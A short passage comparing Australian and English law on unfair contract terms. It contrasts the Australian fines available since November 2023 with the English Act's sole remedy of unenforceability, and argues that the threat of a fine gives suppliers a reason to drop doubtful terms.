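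Since November 2023, Australian courts have also been able to fine a company for including an unfair term in such a contract, with maximum penalties of A$50 million or more. Under the English Act, the supplier risks only losing the term's protection if a customer challenges it. Few small customers will go to trial over £2,000, so an English supplier can leave a doubtful term in thousands of contracts with little financial risk. The threat of a fine gives Australian suppliers a good reason to remove it.
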